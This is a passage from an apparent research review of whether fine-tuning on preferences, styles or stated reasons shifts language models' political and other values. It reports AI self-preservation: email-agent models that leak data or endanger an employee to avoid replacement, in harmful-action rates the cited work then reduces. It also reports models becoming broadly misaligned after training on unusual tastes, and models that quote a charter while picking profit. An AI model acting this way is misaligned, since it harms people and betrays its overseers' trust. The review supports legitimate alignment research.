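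The two training sets may also have been more similar than their names suggest. Florida, Georgia and the Carolinas are both coastal and Southern, and Terry doesn't explain how the coastal set treats them.

### New opinions, incoherence or noise

One of Terry's explanations is that the copies learned to state opinions because every training answer flatly states a preference. This fits the ICE ratings, since a 5 is close to not taking a side and a more opinionated model would move away from the middle. But it doesn't account for the gay marriage ratings, because the starting model already gave a strong rating of 9.

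Another explanation is that the copies became less coherent, and that the wider spread of ratings is mostly noise. Noise can look like a political shift when the starting model is near one end of the scale. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a damaged copy picks a random digit 40% of the time and otherwise answers as before. Random digits average 4.5, so its mean rating becomes

$$\text{gay marriage: } 0.6 \times 9 + 0.4 \times 4.5 = 7.2 \qquad \text{ICE: } 0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 4.5 = 4.8$$

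The copy seems to have become more conservative about gay marriage, but noise accounts for this result, and the copy has not acquired a view. Both copies also often rated ICE 0, which random digits would produce only 4% of the time. New opinions account for that result, so both noise and new opinions may have been at work.

Terry also asked the copies to explain their most surprising ratings 50 times each. When explaining its rating of 1 for gay marriage, the Southern copy variously defended the rating ("The choice of 1 was to show that I do not support gay marriage"), retracted it ("My response should have been a 9") and contradicted it ("Marriage equality is a basic human right"). When asked why it had given abortion a 9, the coastal copy once replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection." The coastal copy was incoherent more often than the Southern copy, and it defended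 its ratings less often even when Terry excluded incoherent replies.

These explanations are a harsh test, because Terry inserted the rating into the conversation before asking for the reason, so a copy might have to justify a rating it would rarely have given. However, the copies' explanations were about as confused for ordinary ratings that matched the starting model's, while the starting model almost always gave a straightforward reason. A stance that a copy supports in some samples and withdraws or contradicts in others would not meet the criteria for value transfer, whichever way the ratings had moved.

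The format of the data may have contributed to the confusion. With one question and 99 different answers, a model can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/99, which leaves an average loss of ln 99, or about 4.6, however long the training lasts. Each example therefore keeps pushing the weights toward a different team, but all the examples in both sets push the model toward replying with a short name. One of the Southern copy's explanations for giving the Democratic Party a 0 was just "Pragmatic Republicans", which resembles a team name. This account is untested, but it would explain why the copies resembled each other.

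Terry does not report checking whether either copy had learned its regional preference. If the Southern copy did not favour Southern teams when someone rephrased the question, it would have had no preference to carry over into politics.

### Neutral data that moves political scores

Kamal and colleagues tested the more general question of whether political training data moves political scores more than neutral data does. They found a neutral and a political dataset for each of four tasks. For conversation, for example, the neutral set contained general chats and the political set contained American voters' discussions of politics with language models. For question answering, the neutral set contained mathematics problems and the political set contained Canadian political question sessions. They trained a separate copy of each of four small open models on each dataset, then gave every copy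 the Political Compass Test using many combinations of prompts and sampling settings.

The detailed results cover the test's two scores, social and economic, for 15 combinations of model and task. The neutral copy differed significantly from the starting model in 25 of these 30 comparisons, and the political copy in 21. Kamal and colleagues conclude that the models' scores change independently of the content of the training data.

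That conclusion is too strong, because the neutral and political copies also differed significantly from each other in 25 of the 30 comparisons. The choice of data clearly affected where the scores ended up, though it had little effect on how often they moved. The political datasets were also not designed to favor one side, so there was no predicted direction for the shift.

Kamal and colleagues also classified each changed answer as a move to the left or to the right. The table gives the share of leftward moves in two of the models.

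| Training data | Llama | Falcon |
|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews (neutral) | 65% | 57% |
| Mathematics problems (neutral) | 47% | 58% |
| General chats (neutral) | 28% | 73% |
| Summaries of scientific papers (neutral) | 62% | 65% |
| News articles (political) | 46% | 49% |
| Canadian question sessions (political) | 73% | 77% |
| Voters' discussions (political) | 74% | 75% |
| Summaries of political news (political) | 55% | 60% |

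Fine-tuning on general chats moved Llama mostly to the right and Falcon mostly to the left. For all four political datasets, the two models agreed to within six percentage points. Political content may set the direction of a shift in a way that neutral content does not. The evidence is weak, though, because on a second quiz, 8 Values, the gaps between the models for political data were as large as 16 points.

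The 8 Values quiz also scores tradition against progress. This is the study's closest measure of stance toward change, although it probably also reflects ordinary cultural politics. Neutral training changed the score significantly in 8 of 16 cases, and political training did so in 10. Training on mathematics problems moved one model, Mistral, by 17 points on this 100-point scale, and training on Canadian question sessions moved it 10 points the other way. Since mathematics problems favour neither tradition nor progress, a 10-point shift in a copy trained on advice favouring novelty would be very weak evidence that the advice had changed the model's stance.

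Significance here means that a difference is large compared with the variation between prompts and sampling settings. It doesn't account for variation between training runs, because each model had only one fine-tuned copy per dataset. Kamal and colleagues justify using one copy by training three copies of each model on the science summaries and finding them equivalent, but they compared summary quality, not political scores. Even summary quality varied for Falcon, whose score for word overlap with reference summaries was 0.20 in the run they used and 0.48 and 0.46 in the other two.

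### What a neutral arm adds

A study that compares the starting model with one copy trained on slanted data also needs a neutral arm, a second copy trained on data with no slant. Terry's experiment compared two copies trained on opposite slants, so its results could count against its hypothesis without a neutral arm.

The neutral arm shows how each slant moved the model relative to training without one, which comparing the opposed copies can't show. If the novelty copy rises by 10 points and the tradition copy by 2, the slants may have had opposite effects on top of a general rise of 6, or only the novelty slant may have had an effect, on top of a general rise of 2. In Terry's case, a third copy trained to name a favourite colour could have shown whether short, opinionated answers were enough to produce the strange ratings.

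The choice of neutral data affects the measured shift. Judging by the results for Llama, using movie reviews as the baseline would subtract a leftward drift, while using general chats would subtract a rightward one. For the gardening experiment, the neutral set should match the other two sets, except that half of its answers should recommend new remedies and the other half traditional ones.

Repeated training runs are needed as well. Suppose that copies trained on the neutral set with different random seeds have change coefficients, the $b_1$ of the earlier regression, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The difference between two single copies then has a standard deviation of 0.06 × √2, or about 0.085. A transfer effect of 0.20 would stand out from that, but an effect of 0.10 would not. With five copies in each arm, the standard deviation falls to 0.038, and an effect of 0.10 becomes detectable.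 (These figures are invented, since no study has measured this variation for a stance toward change.)

### Stated views and implanted facts

Sometimes a shift appears close to the training topic but doesn't extend to a model's behaviour on other tasks. In *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, this happened with implanted facts. The effect of stated political beliefs weakened with distance from the training topic but still appeared on a test of gender bias.

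The researchers implanted the facts by describing a world in which those facts were true, generating many synthetic documents set in that world, and training a model to predict their text. They concluded that training on stated preferences carries over to actions more readily than training on implanted facts.

Format may partly explain this contrast. *From Style to Facts* describes a large experiment in which Google's Gemini 1.5 models generalised new knowledge much better from question-and-answer data than from article-style documents. Conversations are closer to question-and-answer data, so their effects might have spread further even if they had contained the same facts as the documents.

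The recipe for document training can also affect whether a shift appears. In early experiments for *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), models trained on synthetic documents reliably gave the implanted belief when asked about it directly, but often showed no sign of it in practical tasks. To make the belief more available, the researchers removed a tag at the start of each document, which had tied the knowledge to the tag's presence, and stopped mixing in ordinary text. Earlier researchers had added the tag and the ordinary text to stop models from mentioning implanted facts when nobody had asked. A model can therefore hold a belief that its behaviour doesn't reflect, so a null result on a practical task may be due more to the training recipe than to the absence of the belief.

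The gardening sets have the same question-and-answer format as the data whose effects spread further, but their content matches neither kind of training. The ICML result mildly supports expecting a shift if the spread depends on format, but counts against it if the spread depends on stating a preference.

### Comparing the designs

The table sets Terry's experiment beside those in which researchers compared copies with opposed slants.

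| Experiment | Training data | Outcome measure | Did the copies separate as predicted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | about 1,000 partisan answers per copy | free text scored by GPT-4 | mostly |
| Graham and colleagues, economics | 200 questions with slanted prose answers | scored free text and forced choice | yes |
| Törnberg and colleagues | partisan users' choices between survey answers | forced choice | yes in Qwen, less consistently in other models |
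| Graham and colleagues, classical and popular music | 150 questions with prose answers about taste | scored free text and forced choice | partly |
| Terry | one question with 98 or 99 team names | nine ratings from 0 to 9 | no |

The length of the training answers, the most obvious difference, can't be the whole explanation. Jo trained a model only on the letters of survey options, and its answers on almost all other topics moved toward the public's. But those letters stood for opinions printed in the question, and the questions varied. Terry's data had neither feature. Nobody has kept the slant constant while varying the number of different questions, so question variety remains a possible explanation.

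The strength of the slant could also explain the disagreement. Readers can infer much more about an author's politics from an answer that defends low taxes than from the name of a Southern football team. The results in the table roughly follow this order, with the clearest separation for data that contained political positions and only a partial one for musical taste. The forum post *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* also fits the pattern. It reports that training on neutral conversations rated by people from four countries transferred none of those countries' opinions, though the model was tiny. But the experiments differ in too many other ways for the order to count as a test. A proper test would use the same answers written at several strengths of slant.

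Model and training settings seem less likely to be responsible. Törnberg and colleagues found a directed shift in a smaller Qwen model, so models in that family can shift this way. Terry used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, which found shifts across political topics. A high rate could have damaged the copies, but rates aren't directly comparable between different models and training methods. Graham and colleagues' main experiment doesn't resolve this either, because OpenAI's service lets customers multiply a default rate but doesn't disclose all the details of the training.

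Mukherjee and colleagues did vary the settings systematically, for unsafe and sycophantic advice. Learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and training time changed how far a trait spread mainly by changing how well the model had learned it. On their kind of curve, with an invented intercept of −0.5 and slope of 0.6, a copy that shows a trait in 95% of answers inside the training domain would show it in 69% of answers outside, and one that shows it in 60% inside would show it in 36% outside. Without a measure of how well Terry's copies learned their regional preference, weak learning can't be ruled out as the reason the predicted shift did not appear. In one exception to the relation, when the training domain was extreme sports and the test domain was medicine, the slope for the model OLMo was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models.

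The outcome measures also differ. Nine questions could reveal a large directed shift but might miss a small one, especially in copies whose ratings had become so erratic. Chen and colleagues probably enlarged their shifts by asking for a distinct political ideology. It would be easy to remove the difference in measures by giving Terry's copies the forced-choice questions from the economics study.

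Two changes to the sports data could help show whether Terry's experiment failed because its questions lacked variety or because its slant was too weak. The first would keep the bare team names as answers but ask for them in a hundred different ways, such as whose shirt to buy or which game to watch. The second would keep Terry's single question but have a recognisable fan answer it in a few sentences, mentioning a home town and a family history. If the first change made the copies diverge, the lack of variety would be the more likely cause. If only the second did, the weak slant would be. The gardening sets have varied questions and full answers, like the economics data, but their political signal is at least as faint as that of a list of football teams. They should therefore produce a directed shift if Terry's experiment failed because of its format, and probably no detectable shift if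 it failed because the slant was too weak.

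## Experiments that separate style, choices and reasons

Terry's training data consisted of choices between sports teams, with no reasons and almost no style. The economics answers of Graham and colleagues combined an academic style, a choice of policy and an argument for it. Gardening advice also has a style, recommends the sensor or the mulch, and usually gives a reason, such as that the sensor saves water. If training on this advice shifted a model's view of on-demand minibuses, the style, the choices or the reasons could be responsible. A few experiments have varied one of the three while keeping the others the same, or nearly the same.

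### A famous style on a non-political subject

One researcher took 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace and had GPT-4o mini rewrite them in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. The researcher then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-4.1 on the rewritten excerpts, another on the originals and a third on an equal mixture of the two, and gave each copy the Political Compass Test ten times. Training on the rewritten excerpts made GPT-4.1's answers significantly more authoritarian. Training on the mixture had a smaller effect in the same direction.

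The test has fixed answer options, so no judge could have mistaken a Trump-like tone for a political opinion. Openly right-wing messages in the excerpts are also unlikely to explain the result, because GPT-4o mini labelled nearly all the rewritten excerpts neutral on a five-step scale from very left-wing to very right-wing. Among the rest, more leaned left than right.

That check tested for left-right bias, but the shift was toward authoritarian answers. A passage about beetles can favour neither party and still express contempt for anyone who doubts the speaker. In Trump's tweets, boasts and attacks on opponents are hard to separate from tone, so a faithful rewriting may have added an attitude as well as a style. GPT-4o mini both wrote and labelled the excerpts, so it may have missed any attitude it had added. A stronger control would be to rewrite the essay in the style of an equally boastful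 public figure with libertarian views. If that version also made the model's answers more authoritarian, the tone would be responsible, whereas if it made them more libertarian, the model would be reproducing opinions it associates with that figure.

Recognition seems the more likely explanation. GPT-4.1's training text must include a lot about Trump's opinions, and on the persona account, text in his style is strong evidence of who is speaking. Advice about straw mulch isn't associated with any famous person, so in the gardening experiment style would have to work through weaker associations. Some do exist, and *Subliminal Preference Transfer in LLMs* cites research showing that conservative language favours noun-based constructions and that researchers can infer people's ideology from their posts on non-political subjects. But an ordinary register probably matters less than a famous person's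 style, since the forced choices of Graham and colleagues' copies hardly depended on whether the training answers were academic or conversational.

Subliminal learning is another possible cause. This is when a model picks up traits of the model that wrote its training text, even when the text has no visible connection with those traits. GPT-4o mini was playing Trump when it wrote the excerpts, so some of the role might have passed to GPT-4.1 this way. Repeating the experiment on a model from an unrelated family, such as Qwen, would help rule this out.

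The researcher suggested that the result may also help explain why AI systems tend to express left-wing views, because human raters may reward a style that models associate with the left. A critic replied that a polite, knowledgeable and helpful speaker would more likely avoid politics, and that developers directly train their models to be cautious about politics. The experiment can't settle this, because it shows only that one very distinctive style shifted one model's answers. The ten repetitions also don't show how results vary between training runs or wordings of the test.

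### Old names and a mistaken date

Vocabulary can imply a historical period as well as a person. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for bird species. The model then behaved as if it were the nineteenth century even on subjects unrelated to birds, for example by naming the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

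Old bird names express no preference, so the training data contained neither a choice between policies nor a reason for one. If a model trained on these names also opposes votes for women, it may have acquired a value, or it may mistakenly place itself in a period when that opinion was common. In the second case, correcting its belief about the date should remove the opinion.

A researcher could test this by putting the present date in the prompt and asking a factual question, such as what the latest means of long-distance communication are, and a question about women's right to vote. If the model describes satellite internet and supports the vote, the mistaken date was responsible for its earlier opinion. If it describes satellite internet but still opposes the vote, the opposition comes from something closer to a value than a mistake about the date. If it still describes telegraphs, the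 date in the prompt had no effect and the test has failed.

A model can also answer as if it lived in the past without resisting change. Someone who praises the telegraph as a great recent invention is welcoming something new. By the definition used here, a model that placed itself in 1850 and favoured replacing a canal with a railway would be open to change, even if its answers seemed old-fashioned to a modern reader.

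If the tradition set's wording sounds like a household manual from 1950, the model copy trained on it might reject on-demand minibuses because passengers would need a phone to book them, and nobody carried one in 1950. Researchers could mistake that answer for attachment to fixed routes. To avoid this, designers can describe old remedies in current language and state the date and the town's present bus service in every test question.

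### When a value and a surface feature compete

In real training data, several features usually vary at once. If the people who like new gardening methods also write casually, a model trained on the novelty set could learn either the preference for novelty or the casual style. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which of two such features models follow. It paired a value with a surface feature in a set of examples, then separated them in a test question.

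In one case, a user choosing between AI assistants for legal work always picks the one that avoids causing harm and sends frequent updates over the one that corrects past errors and sends few. In the test question, the assistant that avoids causing harm sends few updates, and the one that corrects past errors sends frequent updates.

| Stage | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | avoids harm, frequent updates (the user's choice) | corrects past errors, few updates |
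| Test | avoids harm, few updates | corrects past errors, frequent updates |

In the test, the model has to predict whether the user would pick option A, which fits the value, or option B, which fits the liking for updates. Ashkinaze and colleagues call the share of value-based predictions the Deep Value Generalization Rate. A model guessing at random would score 50%.

The experiments used eleven values, six from the moral philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties and five from Schwartz's theory. Combining these with twenty pairs of surface preferences that human raters had judged shallow, in eight fields such as health care and finance, gave 400 cases. Each model received 12,000 prompts, each containing 5, 20 or 40 examples and one test question.

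The nine models followed the value in only 30% of predictions on average, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. More examples did not help, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall. Telling the models to go by the user's underlying values raised the average to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because their written reasons often mentioned the surface features. All nine models date from 2024 or early 2025, so current models may behave differently.

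When the researchers told the models which value a user held, the models picked the matching option 95% of the time, so the low score reflects difficulty in working out the value from the user's choices. The design probably added to this difficulty, because the instructions for writing the options forbade naming the value but not the surface feature. An option could therefore include the words "frequent updates" but had to convey the concern about harm through description.

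The test question also has no correct answer, because the value and the feature predict the user's choices equally well in the examples. The score therefore measures only the models' prior. Ashkinaze and colleagues concede that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. Their human participants confirmed that the options expressed the intended values, but only after learning which values to look for, so their accuracy of over 90% is not a human score on the main task.

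The result also has limited bearing on fine-tuning because the models learned from examples in a prompt and predicted someone else's choices. A model can correctly guess that a user likes frequent updates without favouring them itself. The 30% therefore does not measure how often fine-tuning transfers a value.

Tradition, which is relevant to stance toward change, had the highest score, at 51%, followed by universalism at 42%. The benchmark defines tradition as respect for traditional culture and religion, which is not closely related to straw mulch. It leaves out Schwartz's values of self-direction and stimulation because they concern a person's own life more than how an AI system should treat others, so there is no figure for openness to change. Tradition may have scored highest because it is easy to spot. In an exploratory analysis, models were more likely to follow values they rated as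 distinctive and less likely to follow values they rated as popular.

The same design would work for fine-tuning. Researchers could make every answer in the novelty set chatty and every answer in the tradition set formal. They would then show the novelty copy two prewritten answers about buses, a formal one in favour of on-demand minibuses and a chatty one in favour of fixed routes, and record which became more probable after training. The copy would shift toward the formal answer if it had learned the value and toward the chatty answer if it had learned the style. A careful study of value transfer should match the two sets for register, so that style and value don't compete. Leaving them unmatched would show which has the stronger effect, which is more useful for predicting what happens with data that nobody has matched.

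### Choices without reasons

*Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes an experiment in which a researcher fine-tuned models on statements of unusual taste. The dataset contained harmless preferences for unpopular music, architecture and atmospheres, and the models that generated it were not told to be misaligned. After fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on questions from the original study of emergent misalignment. Qwen2.5-32B also became misaligned. For comparison, the researcher trained on an analogous set of popular preferences, to check that the effect depended on the kind of preference and not just on stating preferences.

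Training a model on choices about music, without any arguments for them, can therefore affect its behavior far outside music. Terry's sports data shows that such effects can go in an unexpected direction, and misalignment is not an obvious result of training a model to like unpopular buildings either. One plausible explanation is that someone who dislikes what most people like resembles a contrarian or a villain, and the model took on some of that character.

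If so, the gardening sets contain a confound that matching for tone would not remove. Untried remedies are nearly always uncommon, and those that growers have used for generations are well established, so the novelty copy might learn to prefer the unusual and the tradition copy the popular. On policy questions, a preference for the unusual would favour both on-demand minibuses and a return to horse-drawn trams, whereas a preference for the new would not obviously favour the trams. Designers could separate the two preferences by including some new methods that have caught on quickly and some old ones that almost everyone has abandoned.

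### The same choices with different reasons

The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues kept the choices the same and changed the reasons. It started with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B that had no assistant training. The researchers trained one copy on documents about affordability and the other on documents about attachment to America, in a stage called midtraining, which comes between the original training and fine-tuning. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on cheese, so the later disagreement between their answers must have come from the documents.

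Li and colleagues also tested copies that were trained on the documents and given general assistant training, but not fine-tuned on cheese preferences. In new domains, these copies showed the intended values less strongly than copies that were also fine-tuned on cheese preferences. So the documents determined which value emerged, and fine-tuning on cheese preferences strengthened it. The researchers repeated the training with four random seeds, so chance differences between runs are a less likely explanation here than in most of the studies of political shifts.

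The documents stated their reasons explicitly. The pro-America collection contains 6,400 documents, including product reviews, podcast transcripts and company reports, all about an assistant called Llama. Li and colleagues sorted them by theme, and 1,400 fall under "Core Nationalistic Philosophy". These describe an assistant that judges a cheese by whether it represents American identity and supports American industry. A model trained on many such documents is close to a political position before it is asked about trade, so its pro-America answers on economic policy partly apply a principle it was trained on. The affordability copy was tested on preferences for cheaper things, so the clearest evidence of a shift in political opinions comes from the pro-America copy, whose documents were already more political.

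Li and colleagues also applied the method to a safety problem. In the test scenarios, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and the fine-tuning used single-turn conversations showing the intended conduct. With both stages, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Either stage alone reduced it far less. Fine-tuning instead on conversations that included written reasoning lowered the rates to 48% and 14%, though with enough data this method did about as well as the two stages together on Qwen3-32B.

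A further experiment compared giving reasons with giving more rules. All versions of the guidelines contained the same five rules. One version added explanations of the values behind them, and another of equal length added detailed sub-rules. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop the models from twisting a rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5-32B did this in 20% of cases with the rules alone, 12% with the sub-rules and 2% with the explanations.

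### When choices contradict the reasons

A small number of contrary examples can undo this effect. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a harbour where an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. The dispatcher can either pick the cheapest crew or follow the harbour's charter, which ranks crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages this year and never mentions cost. The researchers gave one copy of a model documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and another copy documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned both copies on 8,192 assignments in which the two motives lead to the same crew.

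On new assignments where the motives conflict, GLM-4.5-Air, the larger of the main models, behaved as its documents had described. The charter copy followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit copy picked the cheapest crew 92% of the time, which reproduces the cheese result in a different setting. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 training examples (2%) with examples favouring the opposite motive. After that change, the charter copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit copy picked the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

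The reversal is less surprising than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well and so give no evidence about which is right. All the informative examples favoured the same motive. Suppose a profit-seeking dispatcher would make the choice in each of the 164 examples 90% of the time, and a charter-following one 10% of the time. Each example would then multiply the odds in favour of profit by nine, so seven would outweigh prior odds of a million to one against it. On this view, it is more surprising that the profit copy still picked the cheapest crew nearly half the time after 164 examples to the contrary.

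A copy's statements about itself were a poor guide to its behavior. In ordinary chat, the charter copy with the contrary examples endorsed the charter about as often as the one without them. But in a price test, the copy with the contrary examples abandoned the charter much more readily as the charter's crew became more expensive relative to the cheapest crew, while the other copy's choices stayed the same.

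The type of later training also matters. In Gemma 4, another model, reading the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points when the researchers taught the task with example answers. The gain was only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct assignments, and the model answered without reasoning first. Models that reasoned first sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition, and the harbour is a simple setting, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact percentages.

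The lesson for the gardening experiment is to look for the few answers in which a preference for newness and some other motive would lead to different advice. If the new remedy is also the water-saving one in 196 answers out of 200, those answers can't show whether the adviser cares about newness or water. The remaining four might determine what the copy learns, but four is far fewer than 164, and it is unclear whether they would have a similar effect.

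### Knowing a reason and acting on it

Researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the method of Li and colleagues to a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote documents describing a world in which Gemini has certain good traits, followed by conversations in which it shows those traits. They deliberately made the tests different from the training conversations. In one test, a simulated patient pressed the model over many turns to confirm a delusion. Fine-tuning on the conversations improved the results on every safety test, with gains ranging from small to large. Training on the documents improved the results on most tests and often added to the effect of the conversations.

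The follow-up did not repeat the test with identical choices and different reasons, so it can't confirm that reasons steer a stronger model in the same way. It does show that a model can describe a value without acting on it. Early versions trained on the documents could list the traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. The researchers got no benefit from the documents for many weeks, and the model often lost other abilities in the process.

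This work accidentally produced one of the closest parallels to implicit framing. The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, and each training example was reasonable on its own. But the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?". It had turned a pattern visible only across the whole dataset into a general habit. A novelty copy might similarly learn to recommend the new remedy whether or not it suits the gardener.

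Many of the training replies opened by reassuring the user about their feelings, which the researchers thought might lead the model to accept delusions. They removed those replies and trained the model again. The share of the model's own replies with such an opening fell from 26% to 20%, but it confirmed delusions as often as before. In contrast to the Trump experiment, the change in style here left the behaviour unchanged.

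The effect of training on reasons can also fade during later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compares three copies of a model similar in size to o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and the third on neither. The documents included the AI's reasons for avoiding the alternative. All three copies then received reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and programming. They still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the documents. In more realistic chats, the copies trained on good and bad behaviour mostly scored alike, and when the three copies acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

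In the cheese experiment, the model read why Llama likes certain cheeses and then learned to express those preferences, so the reasons it had read explained the behavior it was trained on. In OpenAI's experiment, the stories about honest machines had no such connection to the mathematics problems. This may be why the stories had so little lasting effect, although the models, documents and tests also differed.

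### Reasons that are only hinted at

Advice usually gives more than a bare choice but less than a full explanation. A recommendation of the moisture sensor might mention that it saves water, or that hardly anyone on the street will have one yet. The second remark implies that novelty is attractive without stating it as a principle. If the fine-tuned copy learns the reason as well as the choice, the two remarks should lead to different views on policy even though the recommendation is the same.

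| Policy | Copy that learned to save water | Copy that learned to like new things |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce water meters in every home | more support | more support |
| Keep a decades-old ban on garden hoses | more support | less support |
| Replace fixed bus routes with on-demand minibuses | little change | more support |

Models may associate the same choice with different reasons before fine-tuning. One might associate moisture sensors mainly with thrift, and another with a love of gadgets. If both were trained on the same two hundred answers, they could end up with different views on buses, so a null result in one model would not rule out a shift in another. Hints about the reason within the answers should reduce this variation, but probably less than thousands of documents that state the reason outright.

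Baines and colleagues provide some evidence that describing a behavior is less effective than demonstrating it. Their charter had seven clauses, and in one experiment the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. On the other two, the charter documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of correct choices from 19% to 53%, and that of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. A hint is less explicit than a description, so it should extend to undemonstrated cases even less reliably.

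A modified cheese experiment could measure how much a hint changes a model's policy answers. One model would first read documents attributing an adviser's taste for new remedies to saving water, a second would read documents attributing it to the pleasure of trying things, and a third would read unrelated text. All three would then train on the same novelty set with every reason removed. Comparing the third model's policy answers with those of the other two would show which reason it defaults to. Training another copy of the third model on answers with hints would then show how far the hints shift its policy answers.

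### Which element is enough

The experiments differ in which element they show to be sufficient for a shift, and in what kind of shift it was.

| Experiment | Element | Sufficient for |
|---|---|---|
| Essay in Trump's style | style | more authoritarian test answers, unless the rewriting also added attitudes |
| Outdated bird names | style (vocabulary) | acting as if in another century, which need not involve a new value |
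| Deep Value Benchmark | surface features against values | no shift in the model, since it only predicts a user's choices |
| Unpopular tastes | choices | broad misalignment |
| Cheese preferences | stated reasons | setting the direction of a shift, with the choices making it stronger |
| Charter or profit | stated reasons | deciding between motives, until a few clear choices favour the other one |

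None of these experiments shows that style, choices or reasons are individually necessary. For example, stated reasons determined what the cheese preferences meant, but fine-tuning on unpopular tastes had broad effects without any stated reasons.

A gardening set with matched registers and no stated principle could affect a model only through its choices and any reasons they hint at. The closest precedents are the experiments with sports teams and unpopular tastes. Both changed models well beyond the training subject, in directions that the subject matter alone would not have suggested. It is therefore more plausible that the novelty copy would shift in some way than that it would shift specifically toward new policies.

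## Which values move together in training, and what carries them inside the model

If the novelty copy came to favour new policies, its other values would probably change too. A copy that had only become more agreeable or less cautious might give the same answer about minibuses for a different reason. Several groups have trained models on one value at a time and measured how the models' other values changed. Others have looked inside models for the activity that links one topic to another. None of them trained a stance toward change, but some trained similar values.

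### Open-mindedness, curiosity and creativity

In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models on each of 15 values, using existing collections of paired answers. A language model listed the values that each answer expressed. For open-mindedness, the researchers kept the 5,826 pairs in which only one answer expressed it, and used DPO to make that answer more probable. The trained models then responded to 6,360 prompts about 212 political issues, with requests ranging from an essay to a bad rap. The language model that had listed the values in the training answers did the same for these responses.

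The table gives the values that appeared most often alongside the trained one.

| Trained value | Models without assistant training | Models with assistant training |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | empathy, understanding, respect, inclusivity | empathy, inclusivity, understanding, respect |
| Curiosity | empathy, understanding, education, learning | understanding, empathy, inclusivity, innovation |
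| Creativity | empathy, innovation, inclusivity, education | innovation, inclusivity, empathy, understanding |

These values appeared most often, but they may not be the ones that rose most. Empathy and understanding rank high after training on almost anything, including violence. Innovation is more informative because it reached the top five only after training on creativity or curiosity. Training on open-mindedness instead brought respect and inclusivity, which concern people more than methods. A copy that became open-minded in this sense might be kinder to both sides of a dispute about buses without favouring the minibuses.

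The results in the table also depended on an instruction in the prompt to express the trained value. Without it, training raised the share of responses expressing the value from under 2% to between 5% and 11% in models without assistant training, but only from about 3% to about 4% in models with it. The gardening experiment has no such instruction, so an ordinary assistant trained on novelty advice might show very little effect by this measure. Stronger training could increase the effect. When Arora and colleagues lowered β, the DPO setting that keeps a model near its starting point, from 0.1 to 0.01, the share of responses labelled open-minded rose from 17% to 55%, though the prompt still included the instruction.

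Counting value labels is a weak way to measure values. Only 54% of the training answers that the language model labelled curious seemed curious to at least one of three human annotators, compared with 73% for creativity and 78% for open-mindedness. Annotators often took curiosity for engagement, since both can appear as follow-up questions. The same language model also selected the training data and scored the results. If it mislabels a habit of asking questions as curiosity, the fine-tuned model learns to ask questions, and the scoring counts them as curiosity.

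The labels also leave out what a response recommends. An essay praising free buses as an innovation would get the same label as one praising contactless fares as an innovation. To measure a stance toward change, the researchers would have to record which option each essay supports and whether that option is new.

Training on any of the 15 values made the models more inclined to affirm users' opinions and feelings, so a copy trained on a value like openness may also say yes to the bus questions more often. Training on creativity made the models comply with harmful requests more than training on deception or violence did. A copy trained on novelty might therefore support untested policies because it has become less careful, and a study should check for that separately.

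### Sixty-six values compared

*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* measures a model's values by what it does when two values conflict. The researchers took 66 values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained separate versions of four open models, each on a single value, using supervised fine-tuning for all 66 values and DPO for 49 of them. They then gave each trained model 11,188 scenarios in which two values call for different actions, and a judge model scored how well each response followed each value.

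Let $a$ be a model's average score for some value before training on a different value, and $a'$ its score afterwards, both between 0 and 1. The measure of spread is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2ex] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

When the score rises, $G$ is the share of the gap to a perfect score that training has closed. When it falls, $G$ is the share of the original score that training has removed, with a minus sign. Suppose a model scores 0.60 for caution, and training on honesty raises this to 0.70. Training has closed 0.10 of the 0.40 gap, so $G$ is 0.25. If the score had fallen to 0.45 instead, the model would have lost 0.15 of its 0.60, and $G$ would be −0.25.

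In one Qwen model trained with DPO, training on a value closed an average of 33% of that value's gap. The other values moved by an average of 18%, some up and some down, so measuring only the trained value would have missed most of the changes.

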